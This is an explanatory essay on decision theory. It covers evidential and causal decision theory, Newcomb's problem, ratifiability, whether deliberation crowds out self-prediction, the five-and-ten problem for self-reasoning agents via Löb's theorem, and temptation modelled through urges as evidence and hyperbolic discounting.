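*Realistic Newcomb Problems* responds with a case in which the agent does not know that smoking would be bad news. The gene causes a desire so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so they all smoke. The agent lacks the gene but does not know this, and he cannot tell how strong his desire is. If he abstained, he could be confident that he did not have the gene. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends abstaining, although abstaining cannot protect him. The paper expresses some doubt about whether the case is coherent, but it is plausible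 that an agent would misjudge the strength of his own motives.

The tickle defence may not lead to the right choice even when it makes the act uninformative. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* objects that Eells's conclusion follows when one act is dominant, meaning better in every possible state of the world, as smoking is here, but that not all such problems have a dominant act. The defence is therefore convincing for an agent who knows his motives and has a dominant option, but it does not show that the two theories always agree.

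### The counterfactual decision criterion is causal

The counterfactual decision criterion values an act x, given the intended action i, at

the sum, over all y, of P(Y = y | do(x), I = i) × U(y)

The criterion conditions on the agent's intention and intervenes on its act. An agent following causal decision theory should already use all the evidence it has before it acts, including its intention if it knows what it intends. The criterion is therefore causal decision theory with an extra piece of evidence.

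If the intention has the same role as the desire in the smoking case, the criterion gives the same values as the tickle defence, −7 for smoking and −8 for abstaining. The evidential decision theorist has to assume that the act provides no further evidence once the desire is known. The criterion does not need this assumption, because do(x) already removes any evidence the act would have provided. An agent who misread his urge would get the wrong values, but would still find smoking better by 1.

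In the greedy casino, the gambler's choice of theory matters less than whether he knows his own inclination. If he does not know it, the two machines are equally good under either formula. If he knows it, and his reason for switching has nothing to do with the odds, switching is better under both.

Pearl described a similar case in 2013, two years before the casino example appeared, and it led him to a paradox. In his imaginary study, 200 students are assigned at random to school A or school B, and half of those at each school fail a state exam. Another 200 choose their own school, 100 at each, and all of them fail. This could happen if A neglects mathematics, B neglects history, the exam requires both, and students choose the school that teaches their stronger subject.

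Joe is about to choose A. By the formula for two actions, his chance of passing at B is (0.5 − 0 × 0.5)/0.5 = 1, so he should switch. But then he seems to be a student who chooses B, and all the students who chose B failed but would have passed at A. If he switches back, the same reasoning applies again, and he may feel he might as well toss a coin.

Pearl answers that the study describes students who had not seen its results. A student who chooses B because of the results differs from those who chose B without them, so their failure does not show that he will fail. Pearl concludes that Joe should switch when he finds himself about to choose A. But if Joe then reflects that every choice seems futile, this may make him unlike anyone in the study, and Pearl says that nobody can tell from the data what he should do.

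Under the suggested explanation, Joe needs to switch only once. His inclination towards A is evidence that he is weak in mathematics, which B would teach him. Enrolling at B does not make him weak in history instead, so he has no reason to switch back. The paradox, like the apparent regress in the coin game, depends on assuming that his new choice has the same causes as his original inclination.

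### Newcomb's problem

One switch is enough only if the final choice carries no further information about what determines the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb invented a problem in which the choice does carry such information, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that one, or left it empty if it expected her to take both.

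| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about people who take one box and about people who take both, the evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the evidential value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and she gets $1,000 more by taking both whether that box is full or empty.

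What the counterfactual decision criterion adds depends on what the predictor detects. Suppose it detects the agent's first inclination, with 99 per cent accuracy, and knows nothing about any later change of mind. Her expected winnings are then:

| First inclination | If she takes one box | If she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Under the criterion, she should take both boxes in either case. If she knows her inclination, evidential decision theory also recommends this, because her final choice gives no further evidence about the prediction. This is the tickle defence, with her inclination as the tickle.

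The agent's inclination makes a difference of $980,000 and her choice only $1,000. She would therefore do best to be inclined towards one box when the predictor examines her and then take both. She may not be able to arrange this, because if she is used to changing her mind in this way, her first inclination may already be to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal decision theorists can recommend cultivating, before the prediction, a disposition to take one box, while still holding that taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

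Suppose the predictor foresees the final act, perhaps because it knows how the agent deliberates as well as where she starts. Of agents first inclined to take one box, 70 per cent do so and 30 per cent take both, and the predictor is right about 99 per cent of each group. Given only that the agent is first inclined to take one box, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. Under the criterion, taking one box is therefore worth $696,000 and taking both is worth $697,000. Under evidential decision theory, the values are still $990,000 and $11,000, because her final choice is strong evidence about the prediction even when she knows her first inclination.

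The evidential decision theorist can object that people like the agent get $11,000 on average when they take both boxes, not $697,000. They would average $697,000 if something unconnected with the prediction, such as a coin toss, made them take both. But the agent chooses by deliberating, and the predictor has foreseen her deliberation. On this view, do(x) misdescribes her choice by cutting it off from its actual causes.

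Causal decision theorists answer that people who take one box are rich because the predictor gave them a full box. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than other passengers but did not become rich by flying business class. It also imagines a friend who knows what is in the opaque box and wants the agent to have as much money as possible. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would advise her to take both boxes.

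In 1982, Brian Skyrms made a further argument against evidential decision theory, based on the value of information. Suppose the predictor will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. If she sees the contents, her choice can no longer be evidence about them, so she will take both boxes, and her expected payoff is only $11,000. If she pays, she will take only the opaque box, expecting it to be full, and her expected payoff after the payment is $890,000. Evidential decision theory therefore tells her to pay to avoid learning something relevant to her choice.

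This doesn't reduce her expected winnings, and evidential decision theorists still ask why causal decision theorists aren't rich if they are so rational. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that for almost any two theories, one predictably earns more than the other in some cases and less in others. He describes a series of choices in which evidential decision theory does worse. Average winnings in Newcomb's problem are therefore not enough to show which theory is right.

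The mathematics of the counterfactual decision criterion does not settle the matter either, because using do(x) already assumes the causal view. Some philosophers have defended treating one's own act this way. Frank Ramsey held that an agent's present choice cannot be evidence for her about the past, although it can be for other people. Christopher Hitchcock says that an agent should pretend that her act is free of causal influence. Even within causal decision theory, the recommendation can depend on the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Wolfgang Spohn distinguishes a decision from its execution in his model of Newcomb's problem, and argues that causal decision theory then recommends taking one box.

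### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory in the 1960s, came to think that it gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. In 1983 he proposed that an agent should choose an act that is ratifiable, meaning one that still looks best once she has decided on it. He did not define the idea precisely. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, does so using a set of states K that the agent cannot influence, such as what the predictor expected. The expected utility of doing b, for an agent who has decided on a, is

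U(b | a) = the sum, over all k, of P(K = k | X = a) × V(b, k)

where V(b, k) is the value of doing b in state k. Act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as great as U(b | a) for every alternative b.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who has decided to take one box expects $990,000 from taking one and $991,000 from taking both, so taking one box is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, she expects $11,000 from taking both and $10,000 from taking one, so taking both is ratifiable. The figures match those in the table of first inclinations because in each case the agent treats what she has settled on as evidence and then compares the acts causally.

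The counterfactual decision criterion finds the best response to a given intention, whereas ratifiability requires an act that is the best response to the decision to perform it. In the greedy casino, the machine a gambler is inclined to play is never the best response to that inclination. He can still profit by switching once, because the payouts depend on whatever produced his first inclination and not on whether he then changes his mind.

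One switch does not help if someone has foreseen it. In the story of Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory, a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, and that a person dies if and only if the book correctly states where he will be. Suppose the book is right 99 per cent of the time and the man knows this. His chances of survival are:

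| Decision | If he goes to Aleppo | If he stays in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 1% | 99% |
| Stay in Damascus | 99% | 1% |

Neither act is ratifiable, because deciding on either city is evidence that the man would be safer in the other. If Death's book recorded only his first inclination, he could follow the counterfactual decision criterion, go to the other city and almost certainly live. But the book records where he will finally be, so if he changes his mind once, he will probably still meet Death.

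The man fleeing Death may be able to escape by tossing a coin to choose the city. If Death cannot predict the toss, he survives half the time. Once he has decided to toss the coin, he has no reason to think that going straight to either city would be safer, so his decision is ratifiable. Skyrms warns that such a solution is not always available. In a similar problem, randomising might be too expensive, or the predictor might foresee that the agent would randomise, or even how the coin would land.

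Even with ratifiability, evidential decision theory still depends on causal ideas. The agent must identify states that her acts cannot influence, and Skyrms points out that once she has done so, she could apply causal decision theory instead. Jeffrey later conceded that the ratifiability requirement does not make the two theories agree in every case.

### Deliberation as repeated revision

An agent may change its mind several times in response to its own inclinations. Skyrms has modelled deliberation this way. The agent starts with a probability of choosing each act, infers from these how likely each state is, and calculates the expected utility of each act. It then becomes somewhat more likely to choose the act with the higher expected utility, and repeats the calculation with the new probabilities. The model assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts while deliberating,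 which some philosophers deny.

Skyrms describes a mean demon that perfectly predicts which of two acts an agent will perform and punishes that act. The agent loses 50 if she performs the first act and the demon predicted it, and 100 if she performs the second and the demon predicted that. Otherwise she loses nothing. Suppose she is equally likely to perform either act. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 50 = 25 from the first and 0.5 × 100 = 50 from the second, so she shifts towards the first. If her probability of performing the first reaches 0.8, her expected losses are 40 from the first and 20 from the second, so she shifts back. The two acts are equally good when that probability is 2/3, since (2/3) × 50 = (1/3) × 100.

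At that point, she has no reason to shift further, but she still has not chosen an act. Skyrms notes that a deliberator who does not look ahead may never settle. A deliberator who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well take whichever act currently has the higher expected utility, and expect to regret it. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius accept that rational deliberation can end with the deliberator still assigning probability to several acts. Unlike Joyce, Arntzenius thinks such regret counts against the act she then performs. Ahmed thinks deliberation ought to settle on one act.

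Deliberation of this kind also creates a difficulty for the tickle defence, as Huttegger explains. Eells and Jeffrey expected that an evidential decision theorist in Newcomb's problem would learn about her own beliefs and desires as she deliberated. By the end, her choice would give her no further evidence about the prediction, and she would take both boxes. Skyrms showed that she might stop deliberating before she reached that point. Suppose her choice becomes weaker evidence about the prediction as she becomes more certain of what she will do. At first the evidence is strong, so she moves towards taking one box. As she becomes more certain that she will, the probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box gets closer to the probability that it is full if she takes both. When the difference falls to 0.001, it is worth 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000, which is the amount in the transparent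 box. The two options are then equally good, and she stops, almost certain to take one box.

Huttegger's solution is that she should not stop deliberating merely because the options look equally good. As long as her choice is still evidence about the prediction, she may have more to learn about her own attitudes. In his model she keeps learning, and her choice becomes weaker evidence about the prediction. Taking both boxes soon looks better, and she ends up certain that she will take both. This is a reasonable account of an agent who has access to her own reasons, but the model assumes that reflection will eventually reveal everything she could learn from her choice.

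If the predictor knows more about how an agent decides than she can discover by reflection, her choice may remain evidence about the prediction however long she deliberates. Huttegger grants that it can be rational to believe this about oneself. But anyone who believes it must think that something besides her beliefs, desires and rule for choosing influences what she does, and so has to regard her own choice partly as an observer would.

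## Predicting one's own action while still deciding

In Skyrms's model, a deliberating agent keeps revising the probability that it will perform each act. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think an agent should have no such probabilities while still choosing. If they are right, the model is mistaken, and a machine that reasons about what it is about to do may be making the same mistake.

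Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, proposed that a theory of decision must not contain subjective probabilities, or degrees of confidence, for the acts the agent is choosing between. Levi gave the idea its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of it:

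- Weak thesis: a deliberating agent does not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of its options.
- Strong thesis: a deliberating agent does not assign its options any probabilities at all.

Spohn and Levi defend the strong thesis, but only for the person choosing and only for the choice at hand. A waiter may think it 80 per cent likely that a customer will order red wine. The customer may have thought so too on his way to the restaurant, but Levi holds that he must give up that estimate once he starts deciding.

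### The betting argument

Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent has no use for probabilities of the acts it is deciding between. To choose well, it needs to know how likely each result is given each act and how much it values each result, but not how likely it is to perform each act.

His other argument is about bets. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $45, a bet that pays $100 if it rains, his betting rate for rain is 45/100, and on the usual view his probability of rain is therefore 0.45. Spohn argues that this method fails for one's own acts. In Rabinowicz's illustration, an agent prefers act B to act A by slightly less than 5 units of utility. He can buy a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if he does A. The gain of 5 would make A the better act, so he buys the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 would gain him only 2, so he refuses it. Both bets have the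 same ratio of price to prize, 2/3, but he accepts one and refuses the other. He therefore has no betting rate for A and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for A either.

Levi's version has a different problem. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers him a bet that pays S if he does a. At any price below S, his best option is to buy the bet and do a. His betting rate for a is therefore 1, so he is certain he will do a. But Levi also holds that an act is not a real option for someone who is certain he won't do it. That makes a the agent's only option, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this by denying that the agent has probabilities for a and b.

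### The case against the thesis

Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument assumes the agent is certain he will do A if he bets on it. That certainty requires him to be certain of his own rationality, and an agent who can work out which act is rational would then be certain of what he will do. This conclusion contradicts even the weak thesis. Rabinowicz repairs the argument by assuming only that the bet makes A more likely, in which case offering the bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure.

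He accepts the repaired argument as far as it goes, but concludes that bets are a poor way to measure such probabilities, not that the probabilities don't exist. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example of the same problem. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying. This does not show that he has no opinion now. James Joyce likewise argues, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), that Levi relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief.

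Rabinowicz also objects to Levi's version. An agent who would gladly buy the bet and do *a* might not want to buy the bet on its own. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate together, but he will not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that his agent controls both the bet and the act, which leaves no room for such doubt. He adds that agents can coherently have probabilities for their options, and claims only that these probabilities are useless for deliberation and that agents should not use them to set betting rates.

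Rabinowicz suggests two uses for the probabilities an agent assigns to its own options while deciding. The agent can save time by thinking less about options it is unlikely to choose, and changes in these probabilities can explain why the man who meets Death in Damascus keeps changing his mind. Spohn replied privately that these uses belong to a theory of how people deliberate, and that decision theory is not such a theory. Hájek points out that some theories of decision, including those of Skyrms and Arntzenius, do include the process of deliberation.

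Hájek also argues that the strong thesis has strange consequences. People normally revise their probabilities because they learn something, but the customer would lose his 80 per cent estimate merely by starting to deliberate. Suppose also that someone studies an unnamed agent's habits and circumstances, estimates what the agent will choose, and then discovers that he is that agent. His evidence is as good as before, so it is hard to see why he should give up his estimate.

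These objections defeat the betting argument, but some philosophers think the thesis does not depend on it alone. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova says that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis and the best argument for it. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that much of the disagreement is about the meanings of "intention", "prediction" and "belief". A more modest claim, that an agent should not treat a forecast of its choice as a reason for making that choice, is easier to defend. For example, a 90 per cent chance that a smoker will light up does not give the smoker a reason to do so.

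### Probabilities given an earlier intention

Even if the strong thesis is true, it may not apply to probabilities that are conditional on an earlier intention. For the former smoker, one such probability is P(X = 1 | I = 1), the probability that he will light the cigarette given that he is inclined to. Rabinowicz takes the strong thesis to cover only unconditional probabilities, so it would permit this one. Spohn's original principle is stricter and allows only trivial conditional probabilities, such as the probability of an act given that the agent performs it.

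On Rabinowicz's reading, the smoker may have a probability of smoking conditional on I = 1. But once he notices his urge, he knows that I = 1, so this conditional probability becomes his ordinary probability of smoking, which the thesis forbids.

The counterfactual decision criterion intervenes on each act in turn, so it does not need the probability that the agent will perform that act. Spohn and Levi's thesis therefore does not rule out using a known intention as evidence.

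An uncertain intention is more awkward. Spohn points out that if an agent has a probability for any event E that it thinks is correlated with its act, its probability for the act may follow:

P(X = 1) = [P(E) − P(E | X = 0)] / [P(E | X = 1) − P(E | X = 0)]

If an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks that the opaque box is 69.6 per cent likely to be full and that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate whichever choice she makes, her probability of taking only that box is (0.696 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01) = 0.70. On Levi's analysis, Newcomb's problem requires a probability for the prediction, and he therefore denies that it is a proper decision problem.

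Let E be the smoker's urge. If he is certain he has it, P(E) is 1 whatever he goes on to do. The numerator and denominator of the fraction are then both 0, so no probability for his act follows. But suppose he is only 90 per cent sure of the urge, and thinks he would have had it with probability 0.95 if he ends up smoking and 0.75 if he does not. He is then committed to a probability of smoking of (0.90 − 0.75)/(0.95 − 0.75) = 0.75. Under the strong thesis, he could therefore be certain of his intention but not 90 per cent sure of it, at least if he also knows how it is related to his choice. This seems arbitrary, which is another reason to doubt the strong thesis.

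### Intentions as beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher David Velleman thinks that deciding is a way of predicting. On his view, an intention is a belief that one will do something, and this belief helps to make itself true because people want to understand what they are doing. A guest who comes to believe that he is about to leave a party has a motive to leave, because he would find it puzzling to do anything else. He may be equally entitled to believe that he will stay, since that belief would also come true if he formed it.

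Velleman can therefore answer Grice's complaint about "licensed wishful thinking". Wishful thinking is irrational because believing something does not usually make it true, but with an intention it does.

A person can also predict an action without intending it. In *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a volunteer lets neuroscientists put a chip in her brain that controls her thoughts and behaviour. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts that she will go, but she has not decided to. According to the paper, a decision, like a prediction, gives someone a view of her own future, but a decision rests on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. Velleman can reply that the chip, not her belief, will make her walk, so her belief is not an intention.

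But a belief can make itself true without being a good basis for a choice. A nervous speaker who is sure he will stumble may stumble because of that belief. An agent that bases its choice on a belief about what it will do therefore needs some other way to check whether it should do it.

### Why an agent cannot always forecast itself

In *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd argues that a decider cannot in general predict its own decision faster than it can make it. His proof resembles Alan Turing's argument that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

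Suppose a forecasting program could predict any decider's choice before the decider made it. Someone could then build a decider that runs the program on itself and does the opposite of the forecast. The forecast would be wrong, so no such program can exist.

The argument rules out a method that can predict every decider, but many deciders are easy to predict. A program that reaches its answer at once and then checks it a thousand times could predict its decision by skipping the checks. An outside observer could also predict the contrary decider, as long as the decider did not learn the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that even someone with full information cannot always predict what a free agent will do, although the agent does not choose at random.

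Lloyd's argument does not rule out the self-knowledge that Pearl wants. Pearl's machine needs to predict what it will do if it stops deliberating now, not how its deliberation will end. In the coin game, for instance, the inclination comes from a separate process that finishes before deliberation starts.

### The five-and-ten problem

A different problem can arise when an agent does prove something about its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with an easy decision. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note.

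The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which pay out whichever note it takes, a five or a ten. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds such a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the agent searches for long enough, it takes the five, although one would expect it to find no proof in favour of the five and so to take the ten.

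The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P, since it could then prove every statement, including false ones. This is surprising because the principle seems to express only harmless trust in the system. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent because of Löb's theorem when applied to agents that can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

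For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent finds it. Since 5 is greater than 0, its program makes it take the five.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the ten. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part, called the antecedent, is false. So "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is true.
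5. Both halves of P are true. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only logic and the two programs, so the system can carry out this reasoning itself. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. The agent finds this proof and takes the five.

The agent goes wrong at step 4, where it treats the statement about the ten as a fact about the consequences of taking the ten. That statement is true only because the agent does not take the ten, so it gives no information about what the ten would have been worth. The system can also prove "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10" from the code of the surroundings. The two statements do not contradict each other, because both have the same false antecedent.

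The agent makes no logical error, and further thought would not help it, because by taking the five it makes P true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. This agent's rule treats the two notes differently, but an agent that acts on the first proof it finds about both notes can have the same problem. It takes the ten when the surroundings are as simple as these, but when they are harder to predict, the spurious proof may be the shortest, and the agent may find it first.

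People seldom have this difficulty. Someone who knows he will take the ten may think he would have to be blind to take the five. This belief is odd but harmless because it makes the worse option look bad. The agent's belief is equally odd, but it makes the better option look bad.

A proof that makes its own conclusion true can also be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses Löb's theorem to show how programs that can read each other's code can cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for programs that can only search for proofs up to a certain length. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the length limit is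 high enough, two copies of this program playing each other will both find the proof and cooperate.

### Removing the agent's program from the model

The five-and-ten problem does not arise if the agent evaluates its options by intervention. Let X be the note it takes and Y the money it gets. The causal model has two equations:

X = the output of the agent's program

Y = X

To evaluate taking the ten, the agent replaces the first equation with X = 10 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives Y = 10. Doing the same for the five gives Y = 5, so the agent should take the ten. The agent's program might actually output 5, but this doesn't affect the result because the intervention has removed the program from the model. In the changed model, the agent does take the ten, so step 4 no longer applies.

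An agent that is certain it will take the five cannot use conditional probability to evaluate any other option, because it assigns those options probability zero.

Intervention works here because someone has already separated the agent from its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as leaving a hole in the world for the agent, and say that doing so is most of the work. Separating the two is harder if the world contains a second copy of the agent's program. Suppose the ten-dollar note is worth something only if the copy takes a ten as well. Replacing the equation for X changes what the agent does but not what the copy does. If the agent instead asks what would happen if its program gave a different output, both choices should change. But a fixed program with a fixed input can give only one output, so the agent is reasoning about something logically impossible. The do-operator does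 not specify what else would be different in that case.

### Three remedies and their costs

One remedy is for the agent to defy any proof of what it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that for an agent that always obeys such proofs, the statement "if it is provable that I will do this, I will do it" is true of any act, so by Löb's theorem the agent could end up doing something arbitrary. If the agent in the five-and-ten problem instead takes the ten whenever it finds a proof that it won't, the spurious argument fails at step 4, because such a proof would make it take the ten.

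If its proof system is reliable, such an agent never has to carry out its threat, because no proof it would defy can exist. But the threat must be real, so if a bug or a forger gave the agent a convincing false proof that it would not drive off a bridge, it would drive off the bridge. The agent also loses the benefits of self-fulfilling proofs, so it could not cooperate with its copy in the way described above, because a proof of what the copy will do is also a proof of what the agent itself will do.

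Another remedy is random exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action it would not otherwise take and learns from the result. The agent must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its other decisions. An agent that takes the five-dollar note at random once in a hundred rounds loses 5 cents a round on average, and it soon learns that the ten is worth more. The method is much riskier when a single bad action could be fatal, and it is of little use for a decision that comes only once.

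An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and will not hire a thief. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, so exploration would make stealing look profitable, even though an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would not get the job. An agent that acts at random learns the effect of a random act, which may differ from the effect of the same act when it results from the agent's usual way of deciding.

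The last remedy is for the agent to be uncertain about its own computation. It may not have had time to work out what its program will do, or its hardware may be unreliable. Both options then have some probability, and the agent can calculate what to expect from each. But these expectations may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects to be insane if it goes right, so it expects the right path to go badly and keeps going left, even if the right path is better. They add that an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that case.

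All three remedies prevent the agent from being certain of what it will do, as the weak thesis requires. Exploration and uncertainty do so by giving the agent probabilities for its own acts, so anyone who relies on them has to reject the strong thesis. None gives the agent a general account of what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

A machine that distinguishes the action it intends from the action it takes is partly protected from the problem. If it proves only that it is inclined towards the five, "I take the ten" may still be true, because it could change its mind. It loses this protection if it can also prove how its deliberation will end.

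## How reasoning about oneself can defeat temptation

The agent in the five-and-ten problem does worse because of something it proves about itself. People also use what they know about themselves to do better, as when they turn down something they were about to take. Pearl's former smoker quit some time ago and will be glad tomorrow if he hasn't smoked, but for the next few minutes he would rather have a cigarette.

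Temptation is a foreseeable, temporary shift of preference or judgement towards an option that the agent rejects before and after. Gold, a philosopher who writes about willpower, points out that the agent can predict such a shift, so it involves no new information. A reasonable change of mind usually involves new information. If a woman resolves to run every morning and then breaks her ankle, she has learned something that counts against running, and next week she will still think she was right to stop.

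Temptation also differs from akrasia, which is acting against one's present judgement. Philosophers have traditionally equated akrasia with weakness of will, but *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) argues that the two are different. Holton imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. If the man has never intended to give it up, he is akratic, but few people would call him weak-willed. They would if he kept vowing to stop and kept giving in. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat.

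A tempted person can be weak-willed without being akratic, that is, without acting against their own judgement of what is best. According to *Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016), Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that temptation often shifts a person's judgement. A smoker reaching for the lighter may sincerely think that a cigarette would be best. If he always did what he currently judged best, he would smoke it. To refuse, he needs either a reason to correct that judgement or a way to avoid acting on it.

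### The urge as a symptom

Pearl suggests that the smoker can find such a reason in the urge itself. Suppose 20 per cent of his evenings are risky, because he is under stress and one cigarette would probably lead to many more. The other evenings are safe. He gets an urge on 90 per cent of risky evenings and 10 per cent of safe ones. A cigarette is worth +1 to him on a safe evening and −3 on a risky one, and he cannot tell directly which kind of evening it is.

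If he ignores the urge, a cigarette is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = +0.2 on average, so it seems worth having. Once he takes the urge into account, the probability that the evening is risky is

P(risky | urge) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

and the cigarette is worth (0.08 × 1 + 0.18 × (−3)) / 0.26 ≈ −1.77. He should refuse it. This is the counterfactual decision criterion with the urge as the intended action. As in the tickle defence, the evidence comes from the urge and not from what he finally does.

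The urge could be a much weaker sign and still change the decision. If the evening is risky with probability r, the cigarette is worth (1 − r) − 3r = 1 − 4r, which is negative when r is above 1/4. He starts with r = 1/5, so an urge raises r above 1/4 if urges are more than 4/3 times as common on risky evenings as on safe ones.

On an evening without an urge, the risk is under 3 per cent and a cigarette is worth about +0.89, so it seems he should smoke only when he doesn't feel like it. This odd result follows from assuming that he would enjoy the cigarette just as much without the urge. If he would get nothing from smoking without the urge, his best policy is never to smoke.

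For the method to work, the smoker must know roughly how often his urges have come on bad evenings, and he has to estimate this while he wants a cigarette. Holton notes that a strong desire can corrupt judgement, and here it could make tonight seem different from the evenings that ended badly. Even if the smoker draws the right conclusion, he may light up anyway, because correcting his judgement doesn't necessarily weaken his desire.

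The same reasoning favours giving in when the urge is good evidence of a real need. Holton mentions someone who resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and after a day badly wants to drink. Suppose that on 20 per cent of such occasions he is dangerously dehydrated, and that he feels this kind of thirst on 90 per cent of those occasions and 10 per cent of the others. Drinking is worth +3 if he is dehydrated and −1 if he isn't, because it spoils the experiment. Before he considers his thirst, drinking is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2. Given the thirst, it is worth about +1.77, so he should drink. If he had learned from craving cigarettes to treat every strong urge as a reason to resist, he would refuse the water and might harm himself.

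A smoker can be in the same position. Suppose he gets urges on 90 per cent of safe evenings, when he is relaxing with friends, and on only 10 per cent of risky ones. Noticing the urge then raises the value of the cigarette from +0.2 to about +0.89, so it gives him no reason to refuse. He may still want to quit, because those figures leave out the damage that years of smoking would do to his lungs.

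### The choice as a precedent

A smoker who wants to stop "soon" may keep putting it off forever, because no single cigarette does much harm and he can always quit after the next one.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained this pattern, in *Picoeconomics* (1992), and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), by the way people value delayed rewards. A simple version of his formula is

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

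Suppose a woman values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days, and she can have a reward of 6 now or 10 tomorrow. The 6 is worth 6 to her and the 10 is worth 10/2 = 5, so she takes the 6. Three days earlier, the rewards were worth 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/5 = 2, so she preferred to wait for the 10. Her preference reverses half a day before the smaller reward is due, when both are worth 4. If each day of delay had instead halved a reward's value, the 6 would always have been worth 6/5 as much as the 10, and she would never have changed her mind.

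Now suppose she faces the same choice every day. The table shows what she would think today of taking the smaller reward every time and of waiting every time.

| Daily choices taken together | Take 6 every time | Wait for 10 every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 11.00 | 10.83 |
| 4 | 12.50 | 12.83 |

For four choices, taking the smaller rewards is worth 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 12.50, and waiting is worth 10 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 12.83. She still loses 1 by waiting today, but the later choices are far enough away that she prefers waiting in each, and the gains from those choices together exceed that loss.

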